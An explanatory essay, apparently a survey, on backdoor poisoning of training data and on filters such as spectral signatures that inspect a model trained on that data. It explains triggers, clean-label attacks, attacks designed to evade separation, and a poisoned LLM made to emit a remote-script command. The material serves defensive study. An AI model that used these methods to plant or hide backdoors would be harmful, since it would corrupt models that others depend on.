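# Cleaning poisoned training data with a model trained on that data

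## Backdoor poisoning and filters that read a model's features

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden link between a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger, and an answer the attacker wants. The model gives that answer whenever an input contains the trigger. On other inputs it works about as well as it should, so a routine accuracy test does not expose the backdoor. An attacker can install a backdoor without touching the model, by altering or inserting examples in the data that someone else will train it on. This is called backdoor poisoning, and the altered or inserted examples are called poisoned examples.

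The obvious remedy is to find and remove the poisoned examples. Many filters try to do this by running each example through a neural network and analysing the numbers the network computes, rather than the image or text itself. The defender therefore has to pick a network first.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor in a deep network. Its classifier of US street signs recognised ordinary stop signs but classified those with a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. Backdoors also work in text classifiers. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) added the string "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive film reviews and labelled them "negative". The resulting classifier classified positive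 reviews with that string as negative.

Large language models are also vulnerable. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. The poison was meant to make the models respond to a file path containing the word "anthropic" with a command that runs a remote script. Even after further training on clean data, the largest model produced that command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered prompts, though this is a generous way of counting.

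### Who controls what

Data filters are used when someone trains a model on a dataset from an untrusted source. In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) compare this situation with renting training from an untrusted platform and with downloading a finished model. The attacker has the least power when only the dataset is untrusted, because they can change the data but not the training schedule, the model or the system around it, while the defender can change all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could plausibly be a dishonest data curator or crowdworker, or anyone who has compromised a source of the data.

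Even so, researchers usually assume that this attacker knows a lot. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) assume that the attacker knows the victim's network architecture and training algorithm. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) make the same assumptions, and add that the attacker knows which defences the victim might use and can alter up to half of the dataset.

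The defender holds the whole dataset and can train any number of models on it, but at first knows very little about any poison it contains. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the defender does not know whether the data contain any poison, let alone how much, with what trigger or under which label. Like many other papers, though, it gives the defender a clean reference set, a small number of examples believed to contain no poison.

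### Aeroplanes among the birds

Most of this research uses small images, most often from CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. There are ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each.

In one of Tran and colleagues' attacks, the attacker takes 250 pictures of aeroplanes, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. The grey pixel is the trigger, and "bird" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants inputs with the trigger to receive. The target class now holds 5,250 images.

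The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Pictures of birds with the grey pixel are excluded because "bird" is the correct label for them. Tran and colleagues measured the rate on 1,000 test images from the class that supplied the poisoned images. The rate was 74.2% with 250 poisoned aeroplanes and 89.8% with 500. Other triggers and pairs of classes mostly worked better, and the highest rate with 250 images was 99.8%. Accuracy on clean test images stayed between 92% and 93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data. That clean network also misclassified 1.2% of the triggered aeroplanes as birds, so a defence cannot be expected to bring the rate to zero.

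The poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, means little unless it is clear whether the share is of the whole dataset or of one class. The 250 aeroplanes are 5% of the original bird class but only 0.5% of the dataset. The gap widens with the number of classes. Yang and colleagues tested one attack that poisoned 10% of the target class in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, which was 1% of the first dataset and 0.1% of the second. For a filter that handles one class at a time, the relevant rate is the share of the class.

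*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers into patches and stickers, faint patterns blended into the image, natural attributes such as a pair of glasses, and transformations such as a slight warping of the whole image.

Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples carry wrong labels, such as an aeroplane labelled "bird". A person who looks at the picture can see the error, and a simple filter can help select which pictures to check. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted. The 300 images with the worst-fitting labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

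A clean-label attack leaves the correct label in place, so the attacker adds the grey pixel only to pictures of real birds. This alone hardly works, because the network can already recognise the birds without the pixel. When Turner and colleagues put a trigger on a quarter of a class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They therefore distorted the pictures first, enough to make them hard for a network to recognise but not enough to make the label look wrong to a person. The trigger then becomes the easiest cue to learn. With 75 such images, 1.5% of one class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

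Good results on CIFAR-10 deserve some caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. When they retested a selection of defences under harder conditions, performance dropped substantially.

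### Features, and what it means for groups to separate

A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Qi and colleagues write a classifier as two functions in sequence:

f(x) = l(h(x))

Here x is the input, h is everything before the last layer, and l is the last layer. The function h, called the feature extractor or encoder, turns a picture into a vector of numbers, often several hundred of them, which are the picture's features. The last layer takes a weighted sum of the features for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. Any information it uses to tell a bird from a truck must therefore already be in the features. Some filters use the output of a slightly earlier layer, but the principle is the same.

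Each picture is thus a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Of the 5,250 points labelled "bird", 5,000 are clean pictures of birds and 250 are poisoned pictures of aeroplanes with the trigger added. Chen and colleagues reason that a backdoored network classifies the clean pictures as birds because it detects the features of a bird, and the poisoned ones because it detects the features of an aeroplane together with the trigger. If the features record that difference, the poisoned points should lie apart from the clean ones.

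For this purpose, two groups are well separated when the distance between their centres is large compared with the spread within each group. Suppose both groups, measured along the line through their centres, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. If the centres are six units apart, a cut halfway between them catches practically all 250 aeroplanes and discards about 7 of the 5,000 birds. If the centres are one unit apart, the halfway cut misses about 77 aeroplanes and discards about 1,540 birds.

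However, clean classes also vary internally. An ostrich in a field and a sparrow on a branch are both birds, but their features may be far apart. Yang and colleagues point out that this harmless variation can hide poisoned examples and lead a filter to flag clean ones.

### A filter in four steps

Filters of this kind differ a great deal in their statistics but share one plan.

1. **Obtain a model.** Most often the defender trains an ordinary classifier on the whole suspect dataset, knowing that it may pick up a backdoor on the way.
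2. **Compute features.** The defender runs every training example through the feature extractor and keeps the resulting vector.
3. **Score the examples within each class.** The filter compares each vector with others under the same label and gives it a number for how suspicious it is. Scoring all ten classes together would mostly bring out the difference between birds and trucks.
4. **Remove the highest scores and retrain.** The defender sets a cut-off, deletes what lies above it and trains a new model on the rest.

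Most of the new ideas concern the third step. In a method called spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues score each example along the direction in which its class's features vary most. Chen and colleagues divide each class into two clusters and check whether one of them is poison. Yang and colleagues try to rebuild each feature vector as a blend of vectors from clean reference images, then look for a shared pattern in what the blend fails to reproduce.

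The defender uses one model to inspect the data and trains another on the filtered data for deployment. The inspecting model supplies the features, or in some filters the predictions, used to compute the scores. A backdoor in this model does no direct harm because nobody deploys it. Tran and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both train the final model from random weights, so that it doesn't start from a network that has already learned the trigger. The two models can also have different architectures. Qi and colleagues suggest cleaning a dataset with a small network such as ResNet18, then training a larger network of another design, such as a vision transformer, on the result.

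### Counting what a filter catches

Two numbers describe how well a filter sorts the data. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Take a dataset of 50,000 images in which 250 are poisoned (here the attacker has altered existing images instead of adding new ones, which keeps the total round). A filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 2% removes

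0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 poisoned images, and

0.02 × 49,750 = 995 clean images.

Four out of five deleted images are therefore clean, even though the filter is good, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by 199 to 1. Losing 2% of the clean data rarely matters if the losses are spread evenly, but if they all fall in the bird class, that class loses about a fifth of its images.

Missed poison can do far more harm. A filter with a true positive rate of 70% would leave 75 of the 250 poisoned images in place, and Turner and colleagues found that 75 dirty-label images with a small corner pattern were enough to install a backdoor on CIFAR-10. The number that can safely be missed depends on the trigger, because a fainter one needs more examples before the model learns it. In the aeroplane attack with the single grey pixel, Tran and colleagues' filter left 57 of the 250 poisoned images behind, and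 the attack success rate after retraining was still only 2%.

Yang and colleagues also checked that retraining on less data does not remove the backdoor by itself. They deleted randomly chosen images from each class, matching the number their filter had flagged in that class. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate after retraining was 93.56%, compared with 0.54% when they deleted the flagged images.

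### Which model supplies the features?

Scores and cut-offs can only use differences that are present in the inspecting model's features, so the choice of model, the first of the four steps, matters a great deal. Tran et al., Chen et al. and Yang et al. all make the usual choice, a model trained on the suspect data. Such a model has had the chance to learn the trigger, so its features may well separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. But the attacker wrote some of that training data and may have designed it to evade the filter.

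The alternative is to use a model trained on other data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), for instance, assumes the defender has access to CLIP, a public model trained to match images with text, whose features were not shaped by the suspect dataset. But nothing in CLIP's training required those features to change when a single pixel near the corner of an aeroplane picture turns grey.

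## Why raw data is not enough and the filter needs learned features

A defender who inspected the images directly would not have to choose a model. In 2018, Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures, one of the field's founding methods, on raw pixels. The method failed there, but it worked on the features of a network trained on the poisoned data.

### How spectral signatures work

As usual, the method trains a model on the suspect data, scores each example's features class by class, deletes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch. Tran and colleagues used a ResNet, a standard image network, and took the features from a layer near its end because filtering there removed the most poisoned images on average. Many other late layers also worked.

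In the bird class with its 250 poisoned aeroplanes, the filter averages the feature vectors and subtracts the average from each one, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero. It then finds the direction in which the cloud is widest. In linear algebra this is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors; call it v. If R(x) is the feature vector of image x and R̄ is the class average, the image's score is

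score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

An image's score is its squared distance from the average, measured along v. If the poisoned aeroplanes lie far from the birds, they stretch the cloud, and v points roughly from the birds towards the aeroplanes. The aeroplanes then get the highest scores.

The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that many from each class. With a limit of 250, the bird class loses 375 images, at least 125 of them clean. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the filter also deletes 375 images from each of the other nine classes. It deletes 3,750 images in total, about 7.5% of the dataset, to catch up to 250 poisoned ones.

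### Pixels compared with features

The scoring step does not require a neural network, so the vectors could hold raw pixel values, which for a CIFAR-10 image means 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. When Tran and colleagues tried this, the signal from the trigger was too weak to detect. They also tried leaving out the random flips and shifts often applied to training images, which move the trigger around, but this did not help.

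Raw pixels are not enough because clean images vary so much. Turning one pixel grey changes at most three of an image's 3,072 numbers, while two pictures of birds can differ in nearly all of them. Tran and colleagues plotted scores for 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The two groups overlapped when the scores came from pixels and separated clearly when they came from learned features. Even with features, the groups still overlapped a lot when the researchers compared only the lengths of the vectors, and measuring along a random direction did not work either.

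Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on MNIST, using a small pattern of inverted pixels in the corner as the trigger. They split each class into two clusters and checked how well these matched the clean and poisoned examples. With 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the raw images sorted 58.6% of the examples correctly, which is worse than calling every image clean. Clustering the features sorted 99.97% correctly. Raw images were more useful with 33% poisoned, when their accuracy rose to 90.8%.

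Clustering learned features also worked much better than clustering raw images for traffic signs. In *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022) put a 3×3-pixel yellow-green sticker on German 50 km/h signs and labelled them as 80 km/h signs, until they made up a third of the 80 km/h class. Clustering the raw images caught 52% of the poisoned signs and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones, while clustering the features caught 91% and wrongly flagged 3%. Both of these comparisons used clustering, so features also help methods other than spectral signatures.

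### Why a classifier amplifies the trigger

Training a classifier reinforces any cue that predicts the label. The aeroplanes labelled "bird" still look like aeroplanes, so most of their visual content suggests a label that the training data treat as wrong. The grey pixel is the only thing they share that predicts the label "bird". Tran and colleagues argue that training therefore tends to amplify the pixel's signal in the network's features, and that this moves the poisoned images' features away from those of the clean images.

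The explanation from Chen and colleagues, that a poisoned aeroplane still has the features of an aeroplane, does not depend on the network amplifying the trigger. They add that a network has to distinguish aeroplanes from birds, but not one kind of bird from another. In one experiment, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The features of the poisoned digits lay close to those of clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated from one another. This effect should help much less against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images labelled as birds do show birds.

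There is now also some theory about how amplification arises. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class. Without the middle term, this is an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term is a single learned feature, which measures the input along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by a weight β. The best value of β is zero on clean data of the assumed kind, but not on poisoned data. The feature is most useful to the attack when u lines up with the trigger, in which case the poison has turned the feature into a trigger detector.

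Let π be the poisoned share of the class that supplies the poisoned examples, and α the strength of the trigger. The detector shifts the model's output on a triggered input in proportion to πα⁴, while in the linear classifier the shift is proportional to πα². An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples must therefore make the trigger ten times stronger to get the same shift in the linear classifier, but only about three times stronger in the model with the learned feature. On simulated data matched to handwritten 3s and 8s, with π at 1%, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% of the time without it.

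The proofs set u to its ideal direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They studied how easily attacks succeed rather than how easily filters find the poison, so their result supports only the first half of Tran and colleagues' argument. It also shows what can go wrong without feature learning, since β stays at exactly zero if u is fixed at right angles to the trigger, however much poison there is.

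Tran and colleagues measured how the poison changes the shape of a class in feature space. The singular values below indicate how far the points spread along the three widest directions.

| Images in the class | Widest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds only | 1194 | 1116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned aeroplanes | 1613 | 1207 | 1130 |
| Cats only | 1017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1884 | 1031 | 914 |

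With the aeroplanes added, the second and third values (1207 and 1130) are close to the first and second values for the birds alone (1194 and 1116). The same is true of the cats. The poison seems to have added one new direction, with a larger value than any natural one, and moved the others down a place.

### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if the groups are far enough apart. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance greater than σ² in any direction. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' means. If

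‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off on the scores separates the groups almost completely: less than a share ε of the clean images lie above it, and less than a share ε of the poisoned images lie below it. With 5% poison, this still allows nearly as many clean images above the cut-off as poisoned ones, so it makes sense to delete more images than the assumed amount of poison.

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. Along any direction, at most a share ε of a group lies more than σ/√ε from the group's mean. If the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v, a cut-off fits between the groups.

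It remains to show that v points closely enough from one mean to the other. The variance of the mixed class along any direction has two sources. The spread within the groups contributes at most σ², and the gap between the means contributes ε(1 − ε) times its square, measured along that direction. Along the line through the two means, the gap alone contributes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Because v is the direction with the most variance, the variance along v must be at least as large:

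ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)²

The condition on the distance means σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Putting this into the inequality, with ε below one half, gives (v · Δ)² ≥ ⅔‖Δ‖², which is at least 4σ²/ε. The means are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart along v.

With σ² = 1, a class with 5% poison needs a distance of √120, or about 11. At 1% poison, the distance rises to √600, or about 24.5. The version of the result for a finite sample of images uses 10 instead of 6, which raises these distances to about 14 and 32. Fewer poisoned images add less variance to the class, so they have to lie further out to determine the direction of greatest variance.

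These distances are sufficient but not necessary, and the means in Tran and colleagues' example were closer together. Adding the poisoned aeroplanes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 aeroplanes, they made up one eleventh of the class, so their mean was 11 × 6.19 ≈ 68 from the birds' mean. The birds' largest singular value implies a variance of 1194²/5,000 ≈ 285, for which the condition requires a distance of about 137. With 250 aeroplanes, the distance would be 130 and the required distance 190. Yet the filter missed only 7 aeroplanes out of 500. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible shape of distribution, and real features apparently have a more favourable one.

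The more serious problem is that v may not point toward the poison at all. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the poison often differs from the clean images along a direction in which the class as a whole varies little. The direction of greatest variation then reflects natural variety among the birds, and the filter deletes unusual birds. Because the poison can be quite distinct in the features without affecting the scores, *SPECTRE* rescales the features before scoring them.

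### Well-learned backdoors are usually easier to find

If training amplifies the trigger, a network that has learned the backdoor thoroughly should separate poisoned images from clean ones better than a network that has only partly learned it. The main results of Tran and colleagues fit this. Each attack below used 250 poisoned images, and the success rates are from before filtering.

| Target class | Attack success rate | Poisoned images missed |
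|---|---|---|
| Bird (grey pixel) | 74.2% | 57 |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 |
| Bird (another attack) | 97.9% | 0 |
| Cat (another attack) | 98.6% | 0 |
| Deer | 99.3% | 0 |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 |

This pattern comes from comparing eight attacks, not from a controlled experiment. The triggers differ in shape, colour and position, and some classes are more varied than others, so something else could explain both the success rates and the number of poisoned images the filter missed. The full results also fit the pattern less well. One attack with a success rate of 87.8% left only 1 poisoned image behind, while another with 89.5% left 14. An attack that used 500 images and succeeded 99.0% of the time left 4. The pattern roughly held for a second kind of network, VGG, with 500 poisoned images. The filter missed 23 and 12 images in the two attacks with success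 rates near 83%, and at most 1 in every attack above 93%.

Doubling the number of poisoned images with the same trigger also improved learning and detection. With the grey pixel, the filter missed 7 images instead of 57. But more poison is easier to find anyway, because it adds more variance to the class, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of learning.

Hayase and colleagues tested a wider range of poisoned image counts, using a single-pixel trigger. Spectral signatures removed the backdoor when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but failed between about 64 and 256. Attacks in that range can still do damage, since 125 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 63%. Filtering even made the attack more successful, because it deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones. The exact limits depend on the attack, since Tran and colleagues caught all 250 poisoned images in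 half of the attacks in the table.

Some backdoors escape detection even when the network has learned them very well. The traffic-sign attack of Schulth and colleagues succeeded every time, whether the poison made up 33% of the target class or only 2%. Clustering the features caught more than 90% of the poisoned signs at rates of 10% and above, but only 21% at a rate of 5% and none at 2%. At the lowest rate it flagged nearly half of the clean signs, so it was probably splitting the class by some natural difference. Since the attack worked equally well at every rate, the amount of poison seems to affect detection separately from how well the network has learned the trigger.

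Hayase and colleagues produced another exception by dividing the poisoned images into two groups, adding a different pixel to each group, and using both pixels together at test time. The poison amounted to 10% of the target class and the attack succeeded 91% of the time, but spectral signatures missed most of the poisoned images. With two pixels, the poisoned images no longer create a single dominant direction of variation in the class.

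Recent results on code are more mixed still. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, trained a model to summarise Python functions and poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset. They used three kinds of trigger, each of which changed a function's code without changing what it did and made the model give a fixed, false summary. Without a filter, all three worked every time at every poison rate. With the settings researchers normally use for code, which score along ten directions instead of one, filtering and retraining reduced the attack success rate to zero for all three at 1% poison. At 5%, two of the triggers still worked at least 98% of the time after filtering and retraining.

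More poison was therefore harder to remove, the opposite of what the distance condition suggests. This may be partly because Le and colleagues' tests deleted 10% or 15% of the data whatever the poison rate, so at 1% poison they deleted at least ten times as much data as was poisoned. Other settings did much better in some cases, reducing one attack success rate at 5% poison from 100% to 4%, but none worked in every case. Scoring along ten or more directions worked much better at 1% poison, while using one to three worked slightly better at the higher rates.

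The choice of layer also matters. Tran and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both got their best results near the end of the network. But *FLARE* (2024) plots features from many layers, with a tenth of the training data poisoned, and finds exceptions. In an attack that gives each class a different target, images poisoned with a simple patch were more clearly separated from clean ones in the early and middle layers than in the deep ones. When the trigger slightly warped the image instead, most layers showed no clear separation. *FLARE* attributes the earlier successes partly to backdoors that were easy to learn.

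Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that, under their definition of poisoning, an attack that works must leave a detectable statistical trace. The proof applies to a data source that was once clean and guarantees only that detection will do better than guessing, although their test did considerably better than that in experiments. The proof does not imply that the trace will appear in the direction in which a particular network's features vary most.

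In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) treat separation in feature space as an assumption that an attacker can try to break. They instead propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example that contains it changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger.

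"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, there is no general way to tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. In one of its experiments, pasting hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats without changing the labels made the trained model more likely to classify other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat on. A small tennis ball in a picture can likewise push ImageNet classifiers towards the answer "tennis ball", even though nobody has tampered with the training data.

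## Is the dependence circular? The argument step by step

So far, the features that best expose poisoned images have come from networks that learned the attack. This looks like a vicious circle, because the defender has to rely on a model that the attacker helped to train. The worry can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. A filter can flag only examples that its model's features or predictions set apart.
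2. They reliably set poisoned examples apart only if the model has learned to use the trigger.
3. A model that has learned to use the trigger is compromised.
4. A defender cannot trust evidence from a compromised model.

If all four are true, no filter of this kind is trustworthy.

The first step is hard to dispute. A feature at right angles to the trigger cannot detect it, and Seddik and Seddik show that a direction fixed at random does little better. In d dimensions, its squared overlap with the trigger averages 1/d of the maximum, which is 1/3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. This is an extreme case, because the features of a trained network are far from random.

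The third premise is true almost by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the other two. The damage is narrow, though. Seddik and Seddik prove that in their model, accuracy loss on clean inputs grows only with the square of the poison rate in the source class.

### Wrong labels as evidence

A filter does not always need a model that has learned the trigger. In a dirty-label attack, a good classifier that ignores the grey pixel will predict "aeroplane" for a picture labelled "bird", and that mismatch makes the picture suspect. Features from a network trained on other data may also reveal the mismatch by placing the picture among the aeroplanes. In a clean-label attack there is no such mismatch, because the label fits the picture.

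The difficulty is getting a classifier that recognises aeroplanes but has not learned the trigger. A defender with no other data might try cross-validation, a standard remedy for labelling mistakes. The defender splits the data into several parts, called folds, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the fold left out. Repeating this for every fold gives each example a prediction from a model that did not train on it.

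This works very well for ordinary mistakes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a common version, confident learning, with four folds. Depending on the setting, a mislabelled example looked more suspicious than a correctly labelled one in 96.7% to 99.8% of pairs. Between 92% and 97% of the flagged examples were mislabelled.

Ordinary labelling mistakes usually have little in common. If an annotator labels one aeroplane "bird" and another "truck", a model that learns the first mistake is no more likely to make the second. But the attacker's mislabelled examples all share a trigger and a wrong label, so a model trained on the ones in the training folds learns to give the rest the same wrong label.

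Suppose the defender uses five folds on the dataset with 250 poisoned aeroplanes. Each fold contains about 50 of them, so each model trains on about 200. If a model learns the backdoor from those 200, it will confidently predict "bird" for the other 50, and their wrong labels will look correct.

The share of poisoned images that escapes cross-validation should be close to the attack success rate, because both measure how often the model classifies a triggered aeroplane it hasn't trained on as a bird. Tran and colleagues measured a success rate of 74.2% for the grey pixel. At that rate, cross-validation would miss roughly 185 of the 250 poisoned aeroplanes, or somewhat fewer because each model trains on only 200 of them. It would miss nearly every poisoned image in their most successful attack.

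*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives a condition under which confident learning fails, and a backdoor would produce that condition. The method misses a mislabelled aeroplane if the model's probability for "aeroplane" is below a threshold based on the average for that class. A model with a working backdoor assigns a high probability of "bird" to a triggered aeroplane, which leaves little probability for "aeroplane".

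An experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues comes close to a direct test. They added a small red square to a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed the labels of those images to a single class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. For each poisoned image, they took the networks that had not trained on it and measured the margin, which is the network's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The margin rose with the number of other poisoned images in the network's half, so networks trained on more poisoned images scored the wrong label higher relative to the alternatives. The margins of clean images did not change.

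Using more folds makes the problem worse because each model trains on more of the poison. The defender could instead train each model on a single fold, with only about 50 poisoned aeroplanes. That might be too few to teach the model a faint trigger, but the model would also have only 10,000 images to learn from. Some defences train separate models on separate parts of the data and can prove that a limited amount of poison will not change the result. Khaddaj and colleagues say these defences lose a lot of accuracy and can guarantee this only for very few poisoned examples.

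Language models have a similar problem. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model's output with the predictions of a second "draft" model and treats unusual disagreement as a sign of a backdoor. If the draft model has learned the same trigger and response, it can predict the same malicious text, and the detector may miss the backdoor.

### Filtering and robust learning

Cross-validation can work if the models trained on each part of the data resist the backdoor. Manoj and Blum use this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) to prove that filtering poisoned data and learning safely from it are nearly the same problem.

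Their setting has two classes. The attacker applies a "patch", meaning any change from an agreed set, to examples of one class and labels them as the other. Manoj and Blum make several assumptions:

- Some classifier of the kind being trained labels all the clean data correctly.
- The patches do not change an example's true class.
- The defender knows the set of patches the attacker may choose from, but not the one chosen.
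- The dataset contains enough clean examples, mixed in with the poison, for results on the training data to carry over to new data.

They judge a classifier h by its robust loss on a set of examples S:

L(h, S) = the share of examples (x, y) in S for which h(patch(x)) ≠ y for at least one allowed patch

Leaving the example unchanged counts as an allowed patch, so a classifier with low robust loss is accurate on ordinary inputs as well as hard to fool with any patch in the set.

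Robust learning means producing a classifier with low robust loss on new data, despite the poisoned training data. Filtering means finding a subset of the data on which directly minimising the robust loss produces such a classifier. A good filter therefore gives a robust learner, which filters the data and then minimises the robust loss on what remains. The proof allows up to a third of the dataset to be poisoned.

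Manoj and Blum turn a robust learner into a filter by splitting the data randomly in half and training a robust classifier on each half. Each classifier then labels the other half, and the filter deletes every example whose given label differs from the classifier's. This is cross-validation with two folds. It works here because a robust classifier still labels a patched aeroplane as an aeroplane, which does not match the poisoned label "bird".

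If the robust classifiers have an error of at most ε, the filter very probably removes nearly all the poison, and it deletes at most 2ε of the dataset as clean examples. With ε at 1% and 50,000 examples, that is at most 1,000 clean examples. This direction of the argument works only if no more than a sixth of the dataset is poisoned, and it needs a learner that can tolerate twice the actual poison rate. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

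The result shows only that filtering and robust learning are possible or impossible together, not that the defender must already have one to achieve the other. Manoj and Blum also describe a method that starts with neither a filter nor a robust learner. The defender minimises the robust loss on the whole suspect dataset. If the loss is low, the classifier resists every allowed patch, and if it stays high, the defender rejects the dataset as corrupted. In a test on handwritten digits, the robust loss on the training data rose with the amount of poison. The defender needs no trusted model, but does need to know which patches are possible.

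The assumptions behind the equivalence seem demanding for a real image dataset, although *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "mild". A defender rarely has a list of possible triggers, and if the list were long enough to include stickers, blended images and warps, there might be no classifier with a low robust loss. The proofs also do not cover clean-label attacks.

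The equivalence is mainly about how much can be learned from the data. It extends to computing time only where the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently, as with some linear classifiers. It does not show that the features of an ordinary backdoored network contain enough information for a filter. It also does not show that ordinary retraining on the filtered data is safe, because its definition of a good filter assumes the defender will minimise the robust loss afterwards.

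### A compromised model as an instrument

The fourth premise assumes that the defender must trust the inspecting model's predictions, but a filter can use the model's features instead. The model wrongly predicts "bird" for a triggered aeroplane, yet the features behind that prediction may still separate the picture from the real birds. Once the filter has used those features, the defender discards the model.

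Qi and colleagues call the defender's control over training and analysis a "home field" advantage. The defender can even use this control to make the backdoor stronger.

In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this without a clean reference set. They first pick out a few images that are probably clean, using their finding that small distortions change a backdoored model's predictions more for clean images than for poisoned ones. They make the model unlearn those images and train it further on the rest, until it misclassifies clean images but still gives poisoned ones the attacker's label. They then train a new model on the images the first one misclassifies. Across eight attacks, three of them designed to evade defences, the average attack success rate fell to almost zero.

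But the defender's control is limited because the attacker's data still shape the features. The attack needs the last layer to classify a triggered aeroplane as a bird, but the aeroplane's features don't have to differ from those of real birds. An attacker can therefore design the poison so that the network learns similar features for triggered aeroplanes and real birds. In tests by Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' activation clustering caught every poisoned image from the original BadNets attack, but none from an attack designed to stop poisoned and clean images from separating.

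Checking the inspecting model for backdoors first is impractical. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that, for a common type of network, deciding whether some patch forces a chosen answer on every allowed input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder in the worst case than NP-complete problems. A filter can avoid this check because it only has to rank the training examples well, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

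Evidence from a compromised model can therefore be good, but how good depends on the attack. This refutes the argument that no filter can be trustworthy. But the defender still needs some assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, and the attacker may be able to violate that assumption.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) assumes that clean and poisoned data are incompatible, which roughly means that training on one does not help a model with the other. This assumption does not involve features. The paper proves that, if it holds, the subset most compatible with itself must be all clean or all poisoned. The method defended against dirty-label attacks in 22 of 24 scenarios, compared with 5 for the next best of three earlier defences.

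Khaddaj and colleagues instead make the strongest-feature assumption, and argue that an effective attack makes it plausible. A model trained without the poisoned images should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, while a model trained on all of them should do so nearly every time. At some point between none and all, adding one more poisoned image must therefore have a large effect on how often the model gives that label, which is what they mean by a strong feature.

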